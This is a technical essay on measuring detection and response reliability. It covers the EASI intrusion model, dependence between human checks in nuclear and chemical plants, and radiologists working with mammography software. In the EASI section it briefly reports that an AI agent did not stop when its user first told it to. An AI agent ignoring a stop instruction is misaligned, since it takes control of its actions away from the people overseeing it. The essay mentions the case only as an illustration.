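Gordon and Wyss (2005), in *Comparison of Two Methods to Quantify Cyber and Physical Security Effectiveness*, likewise count an alarm that a security officer ignores as no detection. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's probabilistic version of EASI, JAEA (2014), instead counts the guard's interpretation of the alarm as part of communication. Multiplying detection by communication gives the same result either way, but an analyst who takes detection figures from one scheme and communication figures from the other could count the guard's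 mistakes twice or leave them out.

Those mistakes can matter more than the quality of the sensors. If the guard dismisses three in ten real signals as false alarms, independently each time, the probability of interruption falls from 0.907 to 0.684, even with the 2-minute response.

Assessment also takes time. If the guard needs two minutes to decide that an alarm is genuine before the two-minute response begins, the total is four minutes and the probability of interruption falls back to about 0.352. Adams, Snell and colleagues (2005) warn in *Between detection and neutralization* that analysts often treat the communication steps in a response as inconsequential, although these steps can determine the outcome. A drill timed from when the guards set off would leave out the time spent on assessment and communication before then.

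A lapse of attention does the most harm at the detection point that leaves enough time to respond. If the detection rate of a person watching the camera's screen drops from 0.3 to 0.2 late in a shift, the probability of interruption falls from 0.352 to 0.272. The same drop at the outer door would lower it only to 0.343. Vigilance studies report average detection rates, but an analyst needs the rate at the points where there is still time to respond.

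### Testing the assumptions

EASI multiplies the chances that successive sensors fail to raise an alarm, which is correct only if the failures are independent. In the example, communication fails 10% of the time. If the cause is a radio that stays broken throughout the intrusion, the guards hear nothing in about 10% of cases, rather than the 1.2% calculated by assuming independence. With the 4-minute response, this barely changes the probability of interruption (0.348 instead of 0.352), because later alarms were mostly useless anyway. With the 2-minute response, the probability falls from 0.907 to 0.881. Backup detection and successive human checks add less when they fail in the same cases as the original.

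EASI also assumes that the intruder's task times are independent when it adds their variances, but an unskilled intruder may be slow at every task. If the task times in the example were perfectly correlated, the probability of interruption would be 0.385 instead of 0.352.

The spread of the response time has a larger effect. In the 1978 example, the standard deviation is only 4% of the mean. The version of EASI that Gordon and Wyss used defaults to about 30%, and *Vulnerability Assessment of a Physical Protection System Design* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2023) gives the same figure, based on Sandia tests. Using 30% in the 1978 example raises the probability of interruption from 0.352 to 0.50, although the guards are no faster on average. With the 2-minute response, the same change lowers the probability slightly, from 0.907 to 0.896.

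This follows from the margin. When the average response is too late, more variation means that more responses arrive in time by luck, but when the average is early enough, it means that more of them are late. An analyst who knows only the average response time could therefore overestimate or underestimate how many responses arrive in time.

EASI also evaluates one path at a time. Sandia National Laboratories' *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* tells users to identify the most critical scenarios for each target, and the training course uses the lowest effectiveness on any path as the result for the whole facility. This makes sense when an intruder can choose the path. Accidental failures aren't directed at weak points, so an average weighted by how often each kind occurs would be a better estimate for them.

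Ozkutuk and Chirayath tested the single-path assumption by simulating 100,000 intrusions for each of several strategies at a hypothetical nuclear facility. The mean probability of interruption was 0.86 for an intruder who chose a path at random and 0.83 for one who knew the most vulnerable path. The standard deviations were 0.07 and 0.06, so at this facility uncertainty about the inputs affected the probability more than the choice of path did. That may not be true of a facility with one very weak path.

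They also drew the detection probabilities from three types of distribution and found little difference in the means. This is unsurprising because, in EASI's formula with the times held fixed, the probability of interruption changes in direct proportion to each sensor's detection probability, so independent errors above and below the average cancel out. Errors that affect several sensors together, as bad weather might, would not cancel out.

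*Stochastic, multi-path vulnerability assessment of a physical protection system* (Ozkutuk and Chirayath, 2026) criticises EASI for assuming fixed critical detection points. It lets these points shift as the inputs vary and gets a wider range of results. The criticism fits the simplified training version of EASI better than the 1978 formula, which has no sharp cut-off and gives an alarm at the outer door a 13% chance of being in time. However, the paper is right that EASI's single figure hides uncertainty about detection.

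The calculator displayed the example's result as 0.3517906773, although the inputs had only one or two significant digits. If the camera's true detection probability could be between 0.2 and 0.4, the result could be between 0.27 and 0.43. Bennett said from the start that the method's usefulness depends on choosing the right sequences and getting data that reflect them. EASI is therefore more reliable for comparing changes to one arrangement than for estimating how effective that arrangement is.

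### Whether the response works

Interruption is not yet prevention. Bennett and Sasser assumed that the guards who arrive are at least able to delay the intruder until others come, and left the question of how many guards that takes to other methods. Later analysts added a factor for success on arrival, which they call neutralization:

P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralization, given interruption)

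The abstract of *Neutralization and system effectiveness* describes a 1980 computer model, developed for the NRC, that estimated this second probability. If the guards in the 1978 example succeeded in 80% of cases where they arrived in time, effectiveness would be 0.352 × 0.8 = 0.28.

The extra factor matters for machines too. Summer Yue's agent did not stop when she first told it to, but an analyst who measured response time only up to that command would have counted a timely response. The rate of timely response in the three-stage formula therefore has to include both factors.

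The training course teaches students to multiply the two probabilities, although one of its slides describes estimating them in separate models and then multiplying them as "now-discredited". The course kept this method because it didn't have time to teach the better one, which is to simulate each attack from start to finish. It also teaches students to take both probabilities from the same scenario.

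Suppose a pair of guards arrives in time in 90% of cases and succeeds in half of those, while a full team arrives in time in 50% of cases and succeeds in 90% of those. Either plan is 45% effective. An analyst who takes the arrival rate from a model of the pair and the success rate from a model of the full team gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which neither plan can achieve. The success rate has to be that of the people who arrived in time, under the conditions in which they arrived.

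### From buildings to computer networks

By 2005, computers controlled many of the locks and sensors that EASI models, so an attack on the network could change EASI's inputs. Gordon and Wyss compared two ways of allowing for this. Their expected value approach multiplies each detection probability or delay that depends on the network by the probability that the network's defences hold, then runs EASI on the results. If that probability is 0.25, a detection probability of 0.3 becomes 0.075 and a one-minute delay becomes 15 seconds.

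Their bounding approach keeps the two situations apart. It removes everything the network controls, runs EASI on what is left and then calculates:

P(effectiveness) = 1 − [1 − P(physical protection works)] × [1 − P(network protection works)]

Gordon and Wyss preferred the bounding approach because it can identify the path that an intruder would find easiest. There is also a mathematical reason to distrust averages of times near a deadline, although averaging detection probabilities can be harmless. Suppose a lock holds for 6 minutes in half of all cases and fails at once in the other half, and the response always takes 4 minutes. The guards arrive in time in half the cases, but a calculation based on the average delay of 3 minutes gives a probability of zero.

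MacDonald, Clements and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory went further in *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration*, simulating attacks that could move between buildings and networks. In their model of an electrical substation, for example, an attacker could open a switch either by hand or by computer. Every safeguard, whether a door or a firewall, has a detection probability and a delay. A clock starts at the first detection, and the defence succeeds if the response time elapses before the attacker reaches the goal.

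This is still EASI's comparison of remaining time with response time, but the inputs are much weaker. MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that analysts have tested physical safeguards for detection and delay, but that such data are not widely available for computer networks. Their values, including a detection probability of 0.25 and a delay of 3 or 6 minutes for a firewall, are only illustrative. Their model also accounts for how long the response takes, but not for whether it works. Its results can help compare network designs, but they are not measured rates of prevention.

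## Human steps in nuclear and chemical plant risk analysis, 1983 to today

EASI needs the chance that a guard judges an alarm correctly as an input but cannot estimate it. Nuclear safety analysts had the same problem with every task in a control room. They estimate how often a plant will have a serious accident by combining the frequency of initial upsets with the chance that each safeguard then fails. Operating records show how often pumps and valves fail. Analysts cannot feasibly collect such records for the human failures that matter most, according to EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute.

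Human reliability analysis uses models to assign each task a human error probability, which is the share of attempts in which a person would fail.

### THERP and its event trees

The best-known of these models is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), developed at Sandia. Swain and Guttmann (1980) published it as a draft for comment in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final edition followed in 1983. The draft tabulates error probabilities for tasks such as reading a meter, operating a valve or checking a colleague's work. They drew on expert opinion and on data from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries, the military and laboratory experiments. They claimed only that the figures should be adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for rough comparisons among plants.

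An analyst using THERP breaks a job into tasks and draws them as an event tree. At each task, the tree splits into a success branch and a failure branch. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path to get the probability of that path, then adds the probabilities of the paths that end in failure to get the probability that the job fails.

Suppose two people check a gauge in turn, and whoever sees a high reading closes a valve. Each check fails 1 time in 100 and closing the valve fails 1 time in 200. The job fails if both checks fail (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or if at least one succeeds and the valve stays open (0.9999 × 0.005 = 0.0050). The total probability of failure is 0.0051.

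This calculation assumes that the second person is no more likely to fail after the first has failed. THERP lets the analyst drop that assumption by choosing one of five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the second person's error probability without dependence, and is 0.01 in the last two columns.

| Level of dependence | Chance that the second check fails, given that the first failed | With N = 0.01 | Chance that both fail |
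|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.0595 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

With high dependence, the failure probability of the whole job roughly doubles, from 0.0051 to 0.0100. With complete dependence the second check is worthless.

All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One interpretation is that the second person is bound to repeat the first one's failure in a fraction a of cases, and fails at the usual rate, N, in the rest.

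Even low dependence therefore limits how much a better second checker can help. If training cuts the second person's error probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance that both fail falls tenfold under zero dependence. Under low dependence it falls only from 0.0006 to 0.0005, because the 1/20 term remains however good the second person is. Finding out why the two fail together would usually be more useful.

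N has to be the error probability without dependence, which an analyst can't get by averaging over ordinary work. Suppose records show that, of the same set of faults, a first checker misses 10% and a second would miss 1%. At most 1% of the faults can then get past both, but the formula for high dependence gives 0.1 × 0.505, or about 5%. The result is too high because the 1% already includes faults that the first checker also missed. The same mistake can give an impossible result only when the second checker has the lower error rate, but it overstates joint failures in other cases too.

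### What makes the second failure more likely

Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007), in *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, reproduce a widely used checklist based on THERP. The analyst checks whether the same crew performs both actions, close together in time, in the same place, and with no new cues in between. If all four conditions are met, the analyst assigns complete dependence. Meeting fewer conditions generally leads to a lower level of dependence.

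Whaley and colleagues, who analysed event reports at Idaho National Laboratory, think that most dependence comes from mindset. Someone who has misread the state of the plant interprets the next reading the same way. A new cue can correct the misreading, but one is less likely to arrive in a short interval. A different person helps only if they bring a different view. Two crews on different shifts can make the same mistake months apart if both have learned to treat a degraded condition as normal.

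They also warn that analysts often calculate a dependence level without first asking whether one action could affect the other. Two actions can involve the same people in the same room within minutes and still be unrelated. Even the checklist's lowest non-zero level raises a 1% error probability to 6%, so assigning it out of habit can greatly change an estimate.

Two failures are harder to classify when they have the same cause, such as a confusing procedure, but neither influences the other. Whaley and colleagues record this as a shared influence and do not call it dependence. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, count it as dependence because the first failure is evidence that the procedure is bad, which changes the estimate for the second.

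Suppose a procedure is misleading in a tenth of situations. An operator fails 8.2% of the time when it is misleading and 0.2% of the time when it isn't, so the average failure rate is 1%. Once one operator has failed, there is an 82% chance that the procedure is misleading, and the chance that a second operator using it will also fail rises from 1% to 6.8%. That is slightly more than THERP's low dependence, although the two operators may never have met. Leaving shared causes out of "dependence" may suit a database of past events, but an analyst who multiplies average error rates has to include them. Cases that are hard for everybody also make a second failure more likely after a first.

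Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from a first failure that makes conditions worse, for example by adding stress or using up time. Rewriting the procedure would help in the first situation, while extra staff or a longer deadline might help in the second.

### IDHEAS: time, errors and named causes

The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* separates the chance of running out of time (Pt) from the chance of failing for other reasons (Pc).

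For Pt, the analyst compares the time required with the time available, much as in EASI. EASI uses normal distributions, but the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, because its long tail allows for the few crews that often take much longer than the rest.

Suppose crews' completion times follow a lognormal distribution, where half of crews finish within 10 minutes and the natural logarithm of the times has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 20 minutes available, 8.3% of crews run out of time. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a similar figure, 7.6%. With 40 minutes available, the lognormal distribution gives 0.28%, but the normal distribution gives about 1 in a million. A claim that operators will almost never be late therefore depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the slowest crews.

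Pc starts from a base probability for each kind of failure, which depends on how reliable the information is, how familiar the situation is and how complex the task is. Seventeen other conditions, such as fatigue, noise and poor training, can then raise it:

P(failure) = base probability × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + ...] ÷ recovery factor

Each w is the ratio of the error rate with a condition present to the rate without it. If the base error rate is 0.01, and one condition doubles it and another triples it, the result is 0.01 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.04. Multiplying the two effects would give 0.06.

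The recovery factor allows for people correcting the error in time. The NRC asks analysts to credit recovery only if the mistake is reversible, some cue reveals it, someone is responsible for watching for that cue, and the cue comes early enough. Even then, an analyst who adds a second checker as "recovery" may be counting the same check twice, because the base probabilities come from work in which people already checked themselves or each other. The NRC also warns that "there are no truly independent opportunities to correct the errors".

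The NRC has separate guidance for dependence between two human failures. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, tell the analyst to check whether the two actions involve the same system, come close together in time, or share people, a location or a procedure. If none of these links exists, the second error probability does not change. Dependence is complete if both actions use the same procedure, the first is likely to fail because that procedure is faulty, and nobody has an opportunity to correct the problem in between.

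Otherwise the analyst asks how the first failure would change the conditions for the second action. A shared location matters if, say, the first failure fills the control room with smoke, but it may not if the only concern is distraction and the operators work at separate panels. Closeness in time has a negligible effect if the operators have at least four times as long as the second action requires. A successful related action between the two failures breaks the dependence, since it suggests that the crew understood the plant's condition correctly.

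Each remaining effect gets a value Pd, and a quick version of the method combines them with the second action's own error probability, P₂:

P(second failure, given first) = 1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − Pd₁)(1 − Pd₂)...

With P₂ at 0.01 and two invented effects of 0.05 and 0.02, the result is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.078.

This is mathematically the same as THERP's formula. The two effects combine to a = 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.069, and a + (1 − a) × 0.01 is again 0.078. The new method improves on THERP in how it sets a. A THERP analyst picks one of five levels, whereas Kichline and colleagues require a reason for each contribution, which identifies problems the plant can fix.

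Their guidance only raises the probability of the second error. Current practice does not account for the possibility that a first success makes a second more likely. Cheng and colleagues' model does, and in their case study of operators opening a steam relief valve by hand, the estimated error probability for a later step falls when the earlier one succeeds. Ignoring this effect is cautious for a single accident sequence, but it makes the treatment of dependence incomplete.

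### Estimating the levels from data

The values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 had no documented basis when THERP introduced them. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts used them unchanged for four decades. Yang and Park (2026) tried to estimate them in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

They used records of student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. They chose students because professionals rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. If w students failed the first action and m of those also failed the second, the estimate follows from rearranging the THERP formula:

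a = (m − wN) ÷ [w(1 − N)]

The eight pairs of actions in the published example have estimates of about 20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 53%, 53%, 100% and 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%. At these estimates, two checks that each fail 1 time in 100 would both fail between 2 and 10 times in 1,000.

The estimates come from very few failures. Each pair has between 12 and 16 trials, and in six of the eight pairs only one student failed both actions. By ordinary 95% confidence limits, each of those six pairs is compatible with anything from low to high dependence. One of the 100% figures comes from a single student who failed the first action and then the second. Every pair in the table has at least one student who failed both actions, whereas a pair with none would have given an estimate of zero.

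The choice of N probably matters even more. Yang and Park set it to 0.001, a standard value from another method, because any error rate from the experiment might already include dependence. But the students failed some of these actions far more often. In one pair, they failed the second action about 33% of the time overall and 53% of the time after failing the first. For that pair, a is 53% with N at 0.001 and 30% with N at 0.33. An N of 0.33 may be too high, since it includes some dependence, but setting N to 0.001 attributes nearly every repeated error to dependence, when students made some of those errors simply because they found the task difficult.

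Yang and Park also tested which conditions were related to dependence. Dependence was lower when the two actions used different parts of the display, were different types of task or involved different types of error, which fits the older checklists. It was higher when the actions made different mental demands, such as gathering information and then carrying out a step. They suggest such pairs may be successive parts of one task. Whether the actions were on different pages of the paper procedure made no significant difference. Together, the six conditions explained 37% of the variation in dependence.

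Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and it is too small to replace the old values. But it gives some reason to doubt that "low" should be the default for consecutive actions by one person.

### How small a joint error probability can be

If three operator actions each fail 1 time in 1,000 and the analyst treats them as independent, the calculated chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion, which few people believe. Earlier NRC guidance, which EPRI quotes, suggests that the combined probability of all human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000, because analysts can't rule out causes they don't usually model, "even a heart attack".

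The minimum is an allowance for whatever the analyst hasn't thought of. Some methods replace any lower result with the minimum, while the French method MERMOS adds a residual probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 to the failures it can identify. EPRI reviewed the limits on individual error probabilities and concluded that all of them were based on judgement rather than objective evidence.

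EPRI also objected that even small human error probabilities can be too high when conditions are nearly ideal. When some boiling-water reactors lose their normal way of removing heat, operators have tens of hours to start cooling a large pool of water instead. Analysts typically estimate the chance that they fail to do so at about 1 in 100,000. Several systems can provide the cooling, so equipment failure is also unlikely to prevent it, and the human failure can make up a significant part of the estimated risk of core damage. EPRI argued that failure at a simple, well-practised action with so much time for correction should not rank so high, and that the result is of little use for making the plant safer.

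Setting a minimum for the probability that all checks fail together also makes the estimate insensitive to further checks. Three independent checks that each fail 1 time in 100 would all fail once in a million cases, but a minimum of 1 in 100,000 raises that estimate tenfold. Adding a fourth check would then leave the estimate unchanged. The minimum is acceptable for avoiding overconfidence, but an analyst comparing monitoring arrangements should use the estimates without it.

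In 2025 EPRI completed a method that keeps the minimum but shows separately how much it contributes to the estimated risk. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method groups actions that could all fail for one believable reason, such as a crew misunderstanding what a pump needs. The method adds one event to the risk model for each group, and if that event occurs, every action in the group fails. A separate event represents unknown causes and serves as the minimum. An analyst can then see how much of the estimated risk comes from causes the plant could address and how much is an allowance for unknown ones.

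The simplest option is to give the shared event the lowest of the group's probabilities of failing to recognise or decide what to do. If these are 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005, the event gets 0.001. This assumes complete dependence in the thinking part of the task, because all three can't fail together more often than the most reliable one fails. Thornsbury and colleagues allow this option when the probabilities are within about a factor of ten of each other.

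The method also covers a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem. If no other shared cause applies, the recommended probability is 1 in 20,000 when there is more than an hour for recovery and 1 in 2,000 when there is less, because extra staff may not arrive in time. These figures come partly from EPRI's 2010 guide, so they share much of its reliance on judgement. Peer reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws in the method but asked for more documentation of how analysts identify the groups.

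### Chemical plants and the 1-in-10 alarm credit

Chemical companies rarely analyse an operator's task in this much detail. Many use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an upset by the probability that each independent safeguard fails, usually rounded to a power of ten. Analysts usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm fails 1 time in 10. If a tank would overfill once in 10 years without the alarm, they would estimate that it overfills once in 100 years with it.

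The credit implies that monitoring prevents 90% of the accidents to which it applies. People did much worse in vigilance experiments, missing a quarter to a half of signals by the end of a watch. The alarm accounts for the difference, since it signals when to look. The credit would be hard to justify for an operator who has to spot a slow drift on a screen without an alarm, or who gets the alarm among dozens of others.

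The credited 1 in 10 chance of failure covers the whole response, from the physical condition to the end of the danger. The sensor must register the high level, the alarm must sound, the operator must notice it and choose the right action, and the valve must close. Suppose the sensor and the alarm each fail 1% of the time, the operator 5% and the valve 2%. The response then fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.088, just under 1 in 10. If the operator fails 10% of the time instead, the probability rises to 0.136, which exceeds 1 in 10.

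The safeguard must also be independent of whatever caused the upset and of the other safeguards the analyst counts. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, a level gauge stuck while a petrol tank was filling. The operators' alarms depended on the same gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch also failed, and the tank overflowed and exploded.

If 30% of overfills begin with a failed sensor that also feeds the alarm, the response fails in all of those and in a tenth of the others. Its failure probability is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the tank overfills about once in 27 years instead of once in 100. This is THERP's formula again, with a = 0.3 and a piece of equipment as the common cause.

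Two alarms that go to the same operator raise a similar problem. If each response has a 0.1 probability of failure, counting the alarms as separate safeguards gives a joint failure probability of 0.01. If the two responses are highly dependent, the joint probability is 0.1 × 0.55, or 0.055, so the second alarm cuts the risk by less than half. It is also hard to justify crediting the response of an operator whose own mistake caused the upset, because the operator may still hold the belief that led to the mistake when the alarm sounds.

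The operator also needs enough time. Company rules commonly require at least 10 minutes between the alarm and the point of no return, and longer if someone has to go out into the plant. Suppose a tank's alarm sounds when the level is 25 centimetres below the top and rising by 1 centimetre a minute. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice the alarm, 5 to confirm that it is genuine, 8 to reach a hand valve and 3 to close it, which uses 18 of the 25 minutes available. If the plant later fills the tank twice as fast, the operator has only 12.5 minutes and the response fails nearly every time, even with the same alarm, instructions and operator. Lowering the alarm point would restore the time, but it would also cause more alarms in normal operation.

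### What drills can test

A drill can show whether the sequence works as written. The most informative drill is unannounced, starts with a test signal at the sensor, and runs until the valve has moved. On a working plant, the operator may have to describe the last step instead of performing it, and engineers then have to test the valve separately. Timing should start when the signal reaches the alarm point.

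Most plants run too few drills to show that a response fails no more than 1 time in 10. If the true failure rate were 10%, a plant would have a 35% chance of passing 10 drills in a row. A plant needs 29 drills without a failure, or 46 with one failure, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%. A plant with five crews that each drill once a year would need six years to complete 29 drills. Showing a rate below 1% with the same confidence would take 299 drills without a failure.

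Nuclear operators take enough simulator examinations to provide such numbers. In one set of NRC requalification examinations, operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. The researchers compared this with estimates from a simplified method related to THERP, but they didn't assess whether examination performance reflects performance in accidents and drew no direct conclusion about accidents. Operators in an examination know that something is about to go wrong, which removes much of the difficulty of detecting a rare failure. The 1.1% is therefore a better measure of how well operators diagnose and respond to a failure than of how well they notice one.

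Dependence is much harder to test. If two checks each fail 1% of the time, 10,000 trials would produce about one joint failure under zero dependence and six under low dependence. An instructor could save time by staging the first failure and seeing whether the second person catches it. About 100 such trials would produce as many second failures as the 10,000, provided the staged mistake had the same causes as a real one. But if the first person only pretends to misread a gauge, the second may have no reason to misread it too, and the drill would then measure the second person's error rate without dependence.

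### Whether to use weak numbers

Critics have good reason to doubt these probabilities. THERP relied partly on expert opinion, its dependence levels had no documented basis, and the first attempt to re-estimate them used only a handful of errors made by students. EPRI accepts that every human reliability method involves judgement and that there is no consensus on how much credit to give operators. Multiplying several such figures can produce a result that looks far more precise than its inputs.

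An analyst can reply that leaving out the human step still assumes a failure probability for it. In the tank example, a model without the operator predicts either an overfill every 10 years, which assumes the operator always fails, or none, which assumes the operator never fails. An estimate that the operator fails 1 time in 10 is probably closer than either. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.3, the analyst can report one overfill every 33 to 330 years.

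This reply is right about omission, but it justifies only a range, not a particular value. It also doesn't mean operators should always receive credit. Assuming the operator always fails is sensible when a company is deciding whether to install an automatic shutdown, because the error would be on the safe side, but it would be misleading when the company is deciding whether it can do without the operator.

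Swain and Guttmann's more modest aim of comparing arrangements within a plant is easier to defend, since many errors in the estimates affect both sides of a comparison equally, though errors about dependence often don't. Suppose one person's check fails 1 time in 100, and the plant can add either a second person who is equally good or an independent automatic shutdown that fails 1 time in 20. With the shutdown, both safeguards fail in 0.0005 of cases. With the second person, both fail in 0.0001 of cases under zero dependence, 0.0006 under low dependence and 0.005 under high dependence. The second person is therefore the better choice only under zero dependence, and neither drills nor the 2026 estimates can yet establish whether dependence is zero or low.

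## Two checkers and the same hard cases: computer-aided mammography from 2003

Plant analysts mostly have to guess how often two checks fail together, because they see so few joint failures. Breast screening produces far more data. Expert readers, many of them radiologists, examine mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. They miss a fair number of cancers, and researchers can show the same mammograms to dozens of readers and record which cancers each one misses.

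Since the late 1990s, many clinics have given the person reading a mammogram a second checker, a program that marks suspicious areas on the image. By 2016, more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography used one, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), although several studies had found that such programs didn't improve accuracy.

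*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) treats the person reading the mammogram and the program as two parts of one system and calculates the chance that the system misses a cancer. It leaves out false alarms, though the same equations would describe them.

### Why average miss rates are not enough

Suppose the reader searches the images alone, then looks at the program's marks and considers every marked area as carefully as the areas they found themselves. A cancer then goes unnoticed only if both the reader and the program miss it.

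For a particular case x, write h(x) for the chance that the reader overlooks the cancer and m(x) for the chance that the program does. If neither influences the other, the chance that both miss it is m(x) × h(x). Averaging over all cases gives:

P(both miss) = average of m(x) × h(x) = (average m) × (average h) + covariance of m and h

The covariance is positive if the two miss rates tend to be high in the same cases, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. Multiplying the averages is correct only when the covariance is zero.

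In an invented example, 80% of cancers are easy to detect and 20% are difficult. The reader misses 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the difficult ones, or 16% of all cancers. The next table pairs this reader with two programs.

| Program | Misses, easy | Misses, difficult | Misses, average | Product of averages | Both actually miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 60% | 16% | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 26% | 4.2% | 2.4% |

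Program B is clearly worse on its own, but a reader working with B misses only a third as many cancers as one working with A, because B is good at the cases the reader finds hard. A buyer who compared the programs by their average miss rates would wrongly choose A.

The reader and program A fail together nearly three times as often as the product of their average failure rates, although neither affects the other. Their failures are independent within the easy cases and within the difficult cases. A THERP analyst would have to account for the excess with a dependence level chosen by judgement, whereas here it follows from the mix of easy and difficult cases.

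### How often both missed the same cancer

In a British trial, 50 readers each examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with marks from a program called R2 ImageChecker and once without. The program marked the right area in 45 of the cancers and missed the other 15.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) analysed the readers' decisions in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*. Without the program's marks, readers missed cancers in 741 of 2,994 decisions (24.7%). They missed 14.0% of the cancers that the program marked correctly, but 57.1% of those it missed. These readers hadn't seen the program's output for the cases, so it can't have influenced them, and the same cancers were hard for both the readers and the program.

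Both checkers failed in 427 of the 2,994 decisions, or 14.3%. Multiplying their average miss rates gives 0.247 × 0.25, or 6.2%, so the covariance adds about 8 percentage points.

This greatly reduces how much the program could help. If readers had recalled every cancer the program correctly marked, as well as every cancer they found unaided, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. If the average rates had been the same but the readers' and program's failures had been independent, it would have fallen to 6.2%. Shared difficulty therefore removed over two-fifths of the improvement expected with independent failures.

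The actual gain was close to zero. With the marks, readers missed 24.2% of cancers, which was not significantly fewer than they missed without them. They still missed 12.4% of the cancers that the program had marked correctly.

### When the marks influence the reader

Alberdi and colleagues observed that some readers used the program's marks to help decide whether to recall a patient, although the designers intended the marks only to show where to look. Some treated a mark as evidence of cancer. One said of a doubtful case that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". Others took the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall.

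The first formula doesn't allow for this. It also requires separate rates for overlooking a cancer and for noticing it but judging it harmless, which researchers can't easily tell apart. Strigini and colleagues had foreseen both problems and proposed a second formula that makes no assumption about how the reader uses the marks:

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses, given program succeeds) × P(program succeeds) + P(reader misses, given program fails) × P(program fails)

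The program succeeds if it marks the cancer. For the British trial with marks, the formula gives 0.124 × 0.75 + 0.594 × 0.25 = 0.242. The formula, like the three-stage identity, always holds when the rates are measured on the same cases.

To predict what happens with other cases, the analyst divides them into classes of similar difficulty, applies the formula to each class and adds the results:

P(reader misses) = sum over classes of [share of cases in the class × P(reader misses, in that class)]

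Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with two classes. The figures are invented, but they considered the sizes realistic.

| Class | Share in trial | Share in field | Program fails | Reader misses, given program fails | Reader misses, given program succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Difficult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

For easy cases the miss rate is 0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07 = 0.143. For difficult cases it is 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41 = 0.605.

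### From the trial mix to the field mix

A trial often includes more difficult cases than ordinary practice. In the example, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235 in the trial and 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189 in the field, although neither the reader nor the program has improved.

An analyst who knows only the trial's overall rates can't make this correction. Over the whole trial, the reader misses 60.8% of cancers when the program fails and 17.6% when it succeeds. In the field, the program's failure rate drops from 13.8% to 10.4%. Combining the new failure rate with the old reader rates gives a predicted miss rate of 22.1% for the reader, which removes less than a third of the error. These two reader rates also depend on the mix of easy and difficult cancers, because easy ones make up a larger share of the program's failures in the field.

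Weighting by class works only if the rates within each class stay the same outside the trial, and they may not. A third of the cases in the British trial were cancers, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening, and vigilance experiments found that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare. The rate in the field could therefore be higher than 0.189 even if the analyst has the right classes in the right proportions.

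### The limit on what a better program can do

For each class, the formula can also take this form:

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses, given program succeeds) + P(program fails) × t

Here t is the reader's miss rate when the program fails minus the miss rate when it succeeds. It is 0.04 for easy cases and 0.50 for difficult ones. The next table shows what different improvements to the program would achieve if readers responded to its successes and failures as before.

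| Program | Miss rate in trial | Miss rate in field |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| A tenth as many failures on easy cases | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| A tenth as many failures on difficult cases | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| No failures | 0.192 | 0.166 |

Improving the program on easy cases hardly helps, although they make up 90% of cases in the field, because readers do almost as well on them when the program fails as when it succeeds. Nearly 90% of the possible gain comes from the remaining 10%, the difficult cases.

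Even if the program marked every cancer, the miss rate would still be 0.166, because readers dismiss that proportion of the cancers it correctly marks. Only a change in the readers or in how they work can lower this rate. In the three-stage formula, dismissing a marked cancer is a failure of detection, because the reader saw the sign but didn't recognise that it needed action.

Averages give the wrong miss rate here too. In the field, the program's average failure rate is 0.104 and the average t is 0.086. Using the product of these averages in the calculation gives a miss rate of 0.175 instead of the correct 0.189, because the program fails most often in the cases where its failures matter most.

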